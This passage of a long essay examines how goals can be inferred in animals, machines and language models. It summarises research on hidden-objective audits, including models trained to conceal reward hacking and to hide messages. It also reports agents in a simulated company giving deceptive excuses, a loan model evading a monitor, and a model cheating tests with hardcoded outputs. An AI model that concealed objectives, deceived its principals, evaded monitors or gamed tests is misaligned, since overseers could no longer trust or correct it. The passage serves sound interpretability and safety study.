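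### Decoding a map from a language model

Researchers can record all of a neural network's *activations*, the numbers it computes, but nobody can record a rat's brain that completely. To interpret activations, researchers often train a *probe*, a small separate model that predicts some fact from them. If the probe predicts accurately on new examples, the activations must contain information about that fact.

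Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined probes with tests of behaviour. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, 300 grids written out as text, with A marking the model's position, G the goal and # the walls. They told the model to reach G in as few steps as possible. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and some were open while others were like mazes.

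The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. The mistakes alone don't show whether the model lacked the goal of reaching the G or had that goal but an inaccurate picture of the grid. The researchers used a probe to reconstruct this picture. The probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and placed the G, on average, less than two squares from its true position. They then worked out the best moves on the reconstructed grid.

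On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were among the best on this map. About 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of direction.

Their figures also support the explanation that the probe was inaccurate. In nearly every condition, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than they fitted the map. Of the moves that were wrong according to the map, between 61 and 87 per cent were right on the real grid, depending on its size. The fit to the map improved when the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the A and the G, but this also gives each move more chances to count as correct.

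They had more success finding signs of a plan. Before the model wrote out any reasoning, a probe predicted its next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. After the reasoning, this rose to 66.5 per cent. From the activations before the reasoning, a probe also predicted the first five moves exactly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent by chance. So the model's activations contained some information about its route before it moved.

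None of this shows that the probes found a goal. The researchers set the goal in the prompt, and a probe that locates the G shows only that the model represents where the G is. A model told to avoid the G would also need to represent its position. The researchers would learn more by keeping the grid the same, changing the instructions, and looking for activations that change with them.

The model's behaviour revealed the one preference that nobody had asked for. In some grids, Arghal and colleagues included a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The map probe could not have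 revealed this preference, because they had trained the probe to recognise only the agent, the goal, walls and open squares.

A probe also can't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. To test this, Arghal and colleagues used *activation patching*, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another and seeing whether its output changes. They chose pairs of grids that differed in the position of the A or the G, so that a move that was best on one was never best on the other. Copying the activations from a single layer did not change the model's move in any of 456 runs, even at the places where their probes had read the map. Copying all the layers at once did change the move. When the same move was best on both grids, patching left it unchanged in all 144 runs, so patching did not simply disrupt the model.

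The researchers infer that the information is spread over many layers, which is plausible, but their successful interventions were very broad. Copying every layer where the model reads the grid is much like showing it the other grid, and copying every layer just before it answers is much like giving it the other answer. Neither intervention separates the model's goal from everything else that differed between the two runs.

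### Audits for planted objectives

An *auditing game* is closer than the grid experiments to the problem developers face, because the investigators do not know the model's objective in advance. One group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and another group tries to discover it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of *reward hacking*, meaning getting high scores in ways its trainers did not intend, and trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

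This result shows that people can sometimes discover an objective that a model is hiding. But it comes from four teams and one model, and nobody can repeat the game after learning the answer. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models and used an AI system as the investigator. They made each model by training one of 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some of the behaviours are obvious, such as always flattering the user. Others are closer to hidden goals, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

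The researchers trained each behaviour into four models. Two learned it from example conversations and two from 40,000 invented documents that described the model behaving that way. The researchers then trained all four not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The investigator, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. It did this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

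With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The most helpful tools worked from outside the model. One had it continue a piece of plain text instead of answering a user, another had it write the user's next message, and a third supplied the opening words of its reply. These tools raised the success rate to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent when a helper model generated many varied prompts for them, but made almost no difference without the helper model.

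Tools for looking inside the models helped less. For models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the investigator's average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. For models with the stronger training, they made the investigator slightly worse on average. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The investigator's average success on these was 22.2 per cent, and no tool of any kind improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

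One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. A *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations down into features people can label, revealed relevant features to do with the format of programming competitions. But the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and did not discover the cheating. Finding an inner state is not enough if the investigator can't work out what it does. The same tool did help with a model that was hostile to regulating AI, where it highlighted features about regulation and the investigator's successes rose from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. The investigator succeeded 15 times out of 16 by supplying the opening words of the model's replies and using a helper model to vary the prompts.

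Another tool added a pattern to the activations that was meant to make the models more honest. It reduced success to 22.3 per cent, partly because the models often reported faults they did not have. If a model reports a hidden aim after an experiment changes it internally, the aim may have been there all along, or the change may have produced the report.

These numbers are poor estimates of how often a real audit would succeed. A stronger investigator might do better, but Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than an objective that emerges gradually. Their investigator also knew that there was something to find, and someone who knew the answer could mark its guesses. Developers who audit a new model have no answer to check against. The audits also did not test whether the planted behaviour came from a represented goal, because the investigator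 only had to describe what the model does.

### Telling a goal from a correlate

A correlate of a goal is something that accompanies the goal but is not the goal itself. Cruise control shows why correlates are hard to rule out. When it is holding a car at 65 miles per hour on a flat road, the speedometer, the signal from the speed sensor and the driver's setting are all at 65, so an engineer could read the target speed from any of them.

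If she pushes the needle down to 60, the car's speed does not change, so the needle is only a correlate. If she lowers the setting to 60, the car slows to 60. But it will also slow to 60 if she leaves the setting alone and adds 5 to the sensor's signal, because the throttle responds only to the difference between the two. The setting and the signal both cause what the car does, but only the setting is its goal. She can tell them apart by driving up a hill with the cruise control switched off, because the signal will fall as the car slows and the setting will stay the same.

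So if we change something inside a system and its behaviour changes direction, we have not necessarily found its goal, because we may have changed its information about the world. If researchers altered only the G's position as represented in the language model's activations, the model might well head for a different square even though its goal had not changed.

Dickinson's two criteria separate the same two things in a rat, what it wants and what it knows. Making the food disgusting changes what the rat wants but not what it knows about the lever. If the experimenter instead makes the food depend on a different action, the rat has something new to learn but still wants the same food.

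In a similar test for the grid model, researchers could tell it to reach the G in some runs and the key in others. They would look for a state that changes with the instruction but stays the same when they move the G or the key. They would then copy only this state from a run with the key instruction into a run with the G instruction. If the state represents the goal, the model should now head for the key, from many starting squares and around walls it has not encountered before. One changed move would be weak evidence, because almost any interference could cause a mistake. The researchers need to see the plasticity and persistence that Braithwaite and Nagel described, directed at the key. So Nagel was right that we rely on behaviour to identify goals, even if the goal itself is a state inside the system.

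This test is much harder to run on an objective that emerged in training, because no instruction switches it on and off. Researchers would have to guess the objective and find situations in which it affects what the model does. One behaviour that Sheshadri and colleagues planted was hiding messages about AI welfare in the model's output, but only when the model believed it was generating synthetic data. Someone who recorded its activations during ordinary conversations might find no sign of this behaviour.

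## The view that a goal is an observer's tool for prediction

Anyone who looks inside a system for its goal assumes that there is one to find. Daniel Dennett thought we could attribute goals without settling whether there is. He argued that someone who says a chess program wants to protect its queen is using a method of prediction, which he called the *intentional stance*, and that the attribution needs no justification beyond the method's success. An attribution must therefore help predict what the system does next, so a goal that people can name only afterwards fails by Dennett's standard.

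### How a prediction earns a goal

Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. We take the *physical stance* when we predict from its materials and the laws of physics, as with a dropped stone. We take the *design stance* when we expect a thing to do what its makers built it to do, as with an alarm clock whose workings we have never seen. We take the *intentional stance* in four steps.

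1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it can perceive.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will do whatever would best get it what it wants if those beliefs were true.

Suppose a player leaves her queen undefended against a chess program. Someone who took the physical stance would have to track the states of billions of transistors to predict the reply. A friend watching the game expects the program to take the queen, because it "wants" to win and can "see" the board. His prediction is less certain but takes almost no effort. It would also hold for a different program on different hardware, or for a human grandmaster.

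For Dennett, a system has a goal if attributing one to it gives us reliable predictions that we could not get as easily in another way. This excludes the marble in the bowl. We can correctly predict where the marble will stop by assuming that it wants to reach the bottom, but we can do so just as easily by knowing that marbles roll downhill.

The stance can also reveal regularities that a physical description hides. Dennett (1992), in *Two Black Boxes*, imagines two boxes connected by a copper wire. In a few billion trials, pressing button *a* on the first box always makes a red light flash on the second, and pressing button *b* always makes a green light flash. The signals in the wire differ from one press to the next, and those that cause red flashes have no physical feature in common. They cause red flashes because they encode true sentences. The first box holds a large store of facts,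 and sends a true sentence for *a* and a false one for *b*. The second box checks each sentence against its own store, and flashes red if the sentence is true and green if it is false. Someone who traced every circuit could predict each flash, but would not know why all the *a*'s cause red ones.

Dennett can therefore accept Hempel and Oppenheim's demand for predictive force, as long as he requires the observer to settle on a goal before seeing the behaviour it is supposed to predict. An observer who revises the goal after every surprise can always find one that fits, but has not predicted any of the behaviour.

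### Rosenberg's case for dropping purposes

The philosopher Alex Rosenberg thinks science should do without purposes. *On the nature of purpose* (Nora_Ammann, 2021) summarises the letters in which he and Dennett debated this. The two agree that every event has ordinary causes and that natural selection produced living things. Rosenberg concludes that Darwin explained purposes away. He grants that talk of purposes was once useful, but he thinks better tools have replaced it and psychology should now give it up, as physics and biology did.

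He challenges anyone who uses the intentional stance to explain how natural selection turns reasons into causes. A cat crouches because of events in its nervous system, and it has that nervous system because of what helped its ancestors survive. The cat's reason then seems to play no part in causing the crouch.

Dennett compares purposes to colours. Physics describes light by its wavelength, without referring to redness, but animals that see red can find ripe fruit. He calls such things "user-illusions", meaning simplified ways of being informed about what matters to us. Nora_Ammann explains them as patterns that let an observer with limited time ignore most of the detail and still predict well. She adds that when people represent purposes to each other, the representations have effects. For example, a parent who tells a child to eat an apple a day to stay healthy may change what the child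 eats. This seems right about people, but it does not apply to plankton, which do not give each other reasons.

Richard Kennaway, commenting on Nora_Ammann's post, pointed out that the letters never mention control systems, and suggested that a purpose is just the setting of such a system. Rosenberg's question then has an ordinary answer, since a thermostat's setting helps cause the heating to come on. Kennaway also complained that evolutionary explanations predict nothing. Someone asked why we have five fingers can say that every other number was less useful, and cite as evidence that the other numbers died out. The complaint is unfair to much of evolutionary biology, which does make predictions, but it shows that Rosenberg's replacement can have the same problem with hindsight as explaining by goals.

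His proposal also has a practical drawback. If we stop saying that the cat is waiting for a mouse and talk only about its ancestors, we can no longer predict that it will follow the scratching across the room. We could recover the prediction by describing the cat's present state in enough detail, but nobody can do this yet.

Okasha describes a position between these two, that talk of goals can be a valuable heuristic for biologists without being literally true. Navigators, for example, can find their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth. Their predictions are excellent even though no such sphere exists. Similarly, a biologist might predict how a damaged embryo will regrow by asking what it is "trying" to become, without believing that it is trying to do anything.

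The Earth's rotation explains the navigators' success. If attributing a goal to an embryo keeps giving correct predictions, something about the embryo must explain that too. Okasha's position lets a biologist use these predictions without settling what that something is. It also answers the claim that goals explain nothing because they have no predictive force, since a heuristic can predict well.

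### How hard is it to find a second reading?

Predictive success would be a poor guide to a system's goal if many incompatible attributions predicted equally well. W. V. Quine raised a similar problem about translation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, it follows that observers who study a speaker from outside can never find a uniquely correct account of what the speaker means and believes. Dennett accepts a version of this but thinks it rarely matters in practice.

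His reason is what he calls the *cryptographer's constraint*. If we find one sensible way to decode a reasonably complex message, we have almost certainly found the only one. It takes great effort to compose a crossword with two complete solutions. It would be far harder to build two translation programs that covered everything people have ever said in any language and worked equally well, but disagreed with each other. Human behaviour is at least as rich as a crossword, so it should be very hard to construct a second reading that fits all of it.

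Real cryptography shows when this argument works. In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon calculated how long a coded message has to be before only one decoding is likely to make sense. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, so it takes about 88 bits of information to specify one. English is predictable enough that each letter of coded text supplies roughly 3.2 bits towards identifying the key. A message may therefore have several sensible decodings until it reaches about 28 letters (88 divided by 3.2), after which there is usually only one. But if the key is random and as long as the message, the message can decode to any text of that length, and nobody can tell which is right.

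The attribution "it wants to win" is short and accounts for thousands of chess moves. An attribution that includes a separate wish for every move is as long as the record of the game, and we could construct one for any game. Dennett's argument therefore applies only to attributions much simpler than the behaviour they explain.

The behaviour must also be varied, because repeating the same behaviour adds no new evidence about the goal. The agents trained on CoinRun played a huge number of levels, but "get the coin" and "run to the right" are both short descriptions, and both fitted every training level. No training level contained a situation where the two goals called for different actions.

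We can construct a second reading of a single action by reversing both the desire and the belief. Suppose a woman goes down to the cellar. Perhaps she wants wine and believes it is there, or perhaps she wants to avoid wine and believes it is in the kitchen. If she then finds a bottle and pours herself a glass, we can keep the second reading only by supposing that she mistakes the wine for grape juice. If she also reads the label, we need another supposition. Each added supposition makes the second reading longer, as Dennett would expect.

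Some rival readings never differ in any prediction that anyone cares about. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at the office and says he left his keycard at home. His colleagues can predict that he will ask someone to let him in, even though there may be no precise answer to whether he believes the keycard is on the bed, in his coat or just somewhere in the flat.

Other double readings are deliberate. A political dog whistle, for example, is a phrase that means one thing to most listeners and another to a chosen few. Dennett points out that a crossword with two solutions is very hard to compose. This suggests that double readings are unlikely to arise by accident, but it is less reassuring about a system that has a reason to produce them.

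### Two ways to make the stance precise

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give a mathematical version of the intentional stance in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They represent a system by its policy, which here means the probability of each action after any sequence of inputs. An observer imagines an environment that responds to the system's actions and contains a hidden signal for success. If no other policy would be more likely to succeed at least once in that environment, the observer may treat the system as though it believed it was in that environment and wanted that success.

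McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one such reading, though it may be trivial. For example, if a goal is achieved whatever a system does, then everything the system does is optimal, so we could attribute that goal to a stone. Most systems have many permissible readings, even though the observer in this framework knows how the system would respond to every input. McGregor and colleagues regard this as a strength, because it captures Dennett's idea that an observer chooses whether and how to take the stance. Their result does not refute the cryptographer's constraint, since a permissible reading can be as complicated as the behaviour itself.

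They also prove that a reading can single out one policy as uniquely optimal only if the system never chooses at random. If an agent does as well as possible by tossing a coin between two actions, it would do equally well by always choosing one of them. We therefore can't predict from its goal and beliefs that it will toss the coin.

Another of their results shows how hard it is to separate beliefs from goals. A castaway might throw messages in bottles into the sea, hoping that somebody will find at least one. She will never learn whether anyone has. She should throw each bottle as if all the earlier ones had been lost, because the next one matters only if they were. An observer could therefore attribute to her the belief that nobody has found a bottle, even if she thinks somebody probably has. Her behaviour alone does not show whether she is pessimistic or just cares about the case in which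 her next bottle makes a difference.

A second approach measures how strongly a system's behaviour points to a particular goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. They start with a candidate utility function U, which scores outcomes, and a system with policy π, then calculate MEG in these steps.

1. For each average score that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. Such a policy assumes a goal and a level of competence and as little else as possible.
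2. Choose whichever of these policies best predicts what the system does, and call it π*.
3. Take the average logarithm of the probability that π* gives to the system's actual decisions.
4. Subtract the same quantity for an observer who guesses at random among the n available options.

For a single decision d in situation s, this gives

MEG = average of [log π*(d | s) − log(1/n)]

and for a series of decisions the terms add up.

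Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best predictor gives a probability of 0.8 to moving towards the cheese and 0.2 to moving away. Its average log probability, using natural logarithms, is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing averages log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. One trial provides weak evidence, but over 20 trials the cheese hypothesis typically makes the mouse's behaviour about 47 times as probable as random movement would.

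A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score, but they kept the simpler definition, on which the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident. The marble is more of a problem, because it also scores 0.69 if we release it to the left or right of the bottom of the bowl and it always rolls towards the bottom. The measure compares a goal with random guessing, whereas Dennett wanted to know whether predicting from the goal takes less work than predicting from a mechanical description.

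The highest-scoring goal can also be the wrong one. MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best policies for an agent that earned points for reaching any square in a goal region of a small grid. As they enlarged the region, the true goal's score fell, because the agent could more easily reach the region by accident. But some other goal always scored highly. The agent went to the nearest squares in the region, so it looked strongly directed towards those alone. An observer who chose the highest-scoring goal would not have expected the agent to accept the other squares.

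They also prove that if an agent can affect next week only through how things stand tomorrow, it must score at least as highly for some goal about tomorrow as for its goal about next week. An observer can therefore find evidence of a distant goal early on, but may mistake a means for the agent's end.

Anyone using the measure has to decide which outcomes to consider. A system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think we would learn little by measuring how far a language model aims at the text it produces.

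### Guessing a destination from half a path

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (November 2026), Doering, Malladi and colleagues tested how early a program can identify a goal. They simulated pedestrians who each had lasting preferences among 24 destinations, such as places to eat or attend a class. Some pedestrians wrongly believed that certain destinations were closed. For each trip, the simulator chose a destination that the pedestrian wanted and believed was open, then a nearly shortest path to it. A neural network estimated the pedestrian's desires and beliefs from the beginning of the path and some of the pedestrian's earlier trips, then used these estimates to predict the destination.

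Halfway along the path, the network's first guess was right about 36 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent for a random guess. Guessing the destination the pedestrian had visited most often was right 12 per cent of the time, or 15 per cent for pedestrians who were new to the network. After nine tenths of the path, the network was right about 59 per cent of the time.

In a harder test, Doering and colleagues changed the network's estimate of a pedestrian's desires or beliefs halfway along, as if the pedestrian now wanted food instead of a class. They compared the destination the network then predicted with the one the simulator separately chose for a pedestrian who had changed in the same way. The two matched in only 6 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the conditions. The simulator's choice was among the network's top five predictions in 33 to 47 per cent of cases, compared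 with about 21 per cent for five random guesses.

So the program could often narrow down the goal in advance but usually could not identify it. Nearly all the useful information came from desires. A version that ignored beliefs predicted destinations about as well, and adding the information that a pedestrian thought the true destination was closed lowered the probability the full network assigned to that destination by only about two percentage points.

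The study is also a small test of Dennett's claim that attributing mental states improves prediction. Halfway along the path, the network trained to estimate desires and beliefs was right 36 per cent of the time, and a similar network with the same information but without that training was right 32 per cent of the time. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the advantage became statistically reliable only later in the path. Even a clear advantage would show only that attributing mental states helps to predict agents whose designers gave them beliefs and desires. Doering and colleagues used a simulation because nobody has a record of real pedestrians' beliefs and desires to check the estimates against.

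### Human words for what AI systems do

People take the intentional stance so readily that they can forget to make a prediction. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) think this has happened in research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people would not want a system to have. They compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and her trainers took this for a new phrase. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every interaction with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been unconsciously cueing the right signs. Nim's longest sentence was 16 signs requesting an orange, in no particular order.

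Summerfield and colleagues find that work on language models also draws conclusions that go beyond the evidence. In one study, models judged better than chance whether transcripts came from tests, and the researchers concluded that models often know when somebody is evaluating them. But classifying transcripts doesn't show that a model knows about its own situation, just as a program that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors. In another study, researchers told models to answer certain questions wrongly and took the wrong answers as a sign that models might hide their abilities, but the models may simply have been following instructions.

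Sometimes the story used in an experiment makes the result sound alarming. Nobody would worry if a model wavered after being told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better. Summerfield and colleagues argue that many scheming experiments have the same structure, but with something like an instruction to shut down in place of the second dessert. They do not deny that AI systems could scheme, and they want better controls because they take the risk seriously. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar criticism of research on deception and flattery by AI systems, and propose a scale of evidence and a checklist for such claims.

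This criticism is compatible with Dennett's view. If "it is pretending" only redescribes the answers a model has already given, the label doesn't help us predict anything. It would be useful if it helped us predict what the model will do once it has no reason to pretend. Summerfield and colleagues compare models to actors, who can play gangsters convincingly without behaving like gangsters at home. An observer who assumes such an actor is ruthless may correctly predict what he does on stage but not what he does after the play.

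It is also harder to take the stance towards a language model than towards an animal. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two helps us infer the third. We can safely assume that a hungry dog wants food, so if it walks past a sausage, it probably has not noticed it. With a language model, we have no independent knowledge of either its drives or its beliefs. Saying that it wants to reduce its training error helps us predict its behaviour about as little as saying that a dog wants to leave descendants helps us predict the dog's. A new prompt may change what the model believes, or just get it to play a role. In an ordinary conversation, the model's only actions are words, so we cannot check what it says against other behaviour.

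Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded bias against certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of those nationalities more critically. Calling the model deceptive does not settle whether it was planning to fool the monitor or had acquired a reflex to write harshly about some people.

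People can also be too reluctant to credit a model with an ability. Millière and Rathkopf (2026) describe two such errors in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. One is to overlook incidental factors that may have stopped a competent model from performing well. The other is to dismiss a model's way of solving a problem because it differs from ours. A strict rule against using human terms would not prevent either error.

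Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, reply to the critics that human terms are justified when they predict. They say that if we work out what an agent is trying to achieve from the first half of a run, we can forecast the second half far better than we could without that hypothesis. They don't claim that the agent has the mental states a person would have. Their standard for using human terms is Dennett's, but they give no figures for the improvement in forecasting.

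Their experiments provide some indirect evidence. In a simulated company, AI agents divided up work on behalf of employees. Private messages showed that two employees, Alice and Carol, refused to work with a colleague named Bob because of past harassment, but one of them had to take the task that involved him. Nobody told Alice's and Carol's agents to act on this. Among the open models, 135 of 140 agents tried to get the task without Bob, even though Alice and Carol were both better prepared for the task with him. The agents usually refused to settle the matter by tossing a coin. In one of the two runs that had a coin toss, the losing agent kept its claim.

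In another experiment, a colleague asked Alice for help at four o'clock, and Bob then proposed a meeting at the same time. Her agent usually asked the colleague to reschedule when Alice had no objection to Bob, but when she did object, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol presented the four o'clock commitment as fixed in 8 of 10 runs. This comparison is the kind of control Summerfield and colleagues asked for, and it supports the hypothesis that the agent was trying to keep Alice away from Bob.

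The label "deceptive" was much less useful for prediction. In the main experiment, 11 of the 20 agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol said nothing deceptive, so someone who had called the model honest would have been surprised by its excuses. Every agent running on another model, Kimi K3, made false or misleading claims in that experiment, but Kimi K3 rarely used the excuse. The excuse experiment included a stricter instruction to keep secrets, which may explain part of GPT-5.6 Sol's change. The goal of avoiding Bob was a better guide to what these agents would do, but Taraz and colleagues already knew to look for that goal because they had put it in the messages.

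## How far observed behaviour narrows down an objective

All four views treat behaviour as evidence of a goal, but they disagree about how much it can show. If having a goal is just a pattern in what a system does and would do, as Braithwaite and Nagel thought, then enough behaviour must show what the goal is. If a goal is a state inside the system or a fact about its history, two systems could behave alike for ever and still have different goals. Dennett expects such pairs to be rare. Computer scientists and economists have worked out exactly what an observer can learn about the goals of agents simple enough to describe mathematically. How much observers can learn depends less on how long they watch than on what changes while they watch.

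### From choices back to a reward

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers supply a reward function and the agent looks for the policy that yields the most reward. Ng and Russell started from the policy, assumed it was the best one for some reward function, and tried to find that function. They thought the answer could help machines learn skills from experts. It could also reveal what a natural system is optimising, which, according to the retrospective objection, nobody can find out in advance.

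Economists have their own version of the method. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) use Danish car taxes to explain why it is useful to know the reward function as well as the behaviour. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has hardly varied, so past sales do not show what Danes would buy if the rate fell. A team of economists used people's choices under the existing tax to estimate what they want from a car, then calculated what the same people would do under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would bring in more revenue and leave most citizens better off. A goal has to support predictions of this kind if it is to explain anything.

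In the standard set-up, an agent is always in one of several states and chooses among several actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* earns a reward r(s,a) and leads to a next state s′, which may depend on chance. The agent aims to maximise its total reward, with a reward *t* steps away multiplied by γᵗ. The *discount factor* γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less.

A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every policy then earns zero and so every policy is the best possible. This is the trivial reading that McGregor and colleagues could give to a stone. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a reward also fits if it gives any positive amount to whatever the agent does in each state and zero to everything else. An agent that always takes its best action shows which action it ranks highest,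 but not by how much. Ng and Russell proposed picking the reward under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but gives us no evidence that the agent has the reward we pick.

An agent that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about its objective than one that always acts optimally. Many researchers assume that agents are *noisily optimal*, meaning they choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones. If Q(s,a) is the total reward the agent can expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and then carrying on as usual, the probability of choosing *a* is proportional to e^(Q(s,a)/λ), where λ measures the noise. If λ is 1 and the agent chooses one action three times as often as another in the same state, the first must be worth log 3, or about 1.1, more. A reward of zero everywhere would make the agent choose all actions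 equally often, so any other pattern of choices rules it out.

An observer cannot tell where the noise in an agent's choices comes from. Economists usually assume that people always choose what is best for them at that moment, but have passing whims that nobody else can see. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves that, with the standard mathematical form for the whims, this model predicts exactly the same behaviour as one in which the agent values some randomness for its own sake. The observer also cannot separate the size of the rewards from the amount of noise. If both double, the probability of each choice stays the same, so an agent that cares twice as much but chooses less carefully can look just like the original.

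### How two rewards can hide behind one policy

Suppose we know how noisy the agent is and have watched it for as long as we like. We can still replace its reward with a different one that predicts the same choices. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and let

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where E[Φ(s′)] is the average of Φ over the states that the action may lead to. Computer scientists call this change *shaping*. It works like a deposit scheme, in which the agent pays Φ(s) on leaving a state and receives γ times Φ(s′) for the state it enters. On the next step it pays Φ(s′) to leave again. That payment comes one step later, so discounting makes it worth γΦ(s′) today, and it cancels the earlier receipt exactly. Over an endless run everything cancels except the payment for leaving the starting state. The agent cannot choose where it starts, so all its policies lose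 the same amount and the best one is still the best.

Ng, Harada and Russell published this result in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The converse is more important for an observer. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) explain in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that if a noisily optimal agent acts in a single environment, every reward that predicts the same behaviour is a shaped version of the true one. Behaviour therefore identifies the reward only up to shaping. Cao and colleagues explain this by counting. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *nk* unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so watching the agent gives only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers. That leaves one unknown for each state, which corresponds to the free choice of Φ in that state.

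A small example shows how different two such rewards can be. An agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 starts in state A. It can "go" to state B, where it earns nothing more, or "stay" in A. An eager agent earns 1 for "go" and 0 for "stay". Shaping these rewards with Φ(A) = 5 and Φ(B) = 0 changes them to 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 for "go" and 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 for "stay". We call an agent with the shaped rewards reluctant.

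| What the agent does | Eager agent's total | Reluctant agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| Goes now | 1 | −4 |
| Stays once, then goes | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | −0.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = −4.1 |
| Stays for ever | 0 | −0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = −5 |

For both agents, going at once is best, and is worth 0.1 more than waiting a step. If the agents are noisy, this gap changes equally for both, so they choose "go" equally often. Yet we would say that the eager agent likes going, while the reluctant one dislikes it and goes only because a long stay in A would be worse.

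There is always a reward function that fits the behaviour of a noisily optimal agent. When λ is 1, one such function rewards each action with the logarithm of the probability that the agent chooses it. An agent with this reward expects the same future value from every state, so it has no reason to look ahead and simply prefers the actions it chooses most often. Watching an agent in one environment therefore cannot show whether it is working towards anything. Adams and Dickinson faced a similar problem with rats that might have been pressing a lever for food or out of habit.

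None of this matters until the environment changes. Van der Laan and colleagues show that while it stays the same, an observer can use the logarithms in place of the true reward and still correctly calculate how much better one policy is than another by the agent's own standards.

### What a second environment adds

Suppose somebody blocks the way to B, so that "go" leads back to A. The eager agent still gets 1 for every "go" and nothing for staying, so it keeps choosing "go". The reluctant agent would lose 4 with every "go" without ever leaving A, but loses only 0.5 a step by staying, so it stays. Nobody could have told the two apart while the way was open, however long they watched.

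Changing the discount factor γ or adding a deadline also separates the two agents. If γ falls to 0.5 and the way is open, the eager agent still leaves at once. The reluctant agent stays, because the total penalty for remaining in A forever is 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 1, which is less than the penalty of 4 for leaving. With γ at 0.9 and a deadline of fifteen steps, the reluctant agent's penalty for staying to the end is about 3.97, so it stays. With sixteen steps the penalty is about 4.07, so it leaves, while the eager agent leaves under either deadline.

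Cao and colleagues prove when observing behaviour in a second environment, or under a second discount rate, is enough to identify the reward up to a constant. Each environment or discount rate leaves the observer with a set of candidate rewards, which are the shaped versions of the true reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simple form of the condition, in which observers cannot rule out a false reward if shaping with some Φ in one environment and some Ψ in the other can both turn the true reward into it. If every such false reward differs from the true one only by a constant, the two environments identify the reward up to that constant, which has no effect on behaviour.

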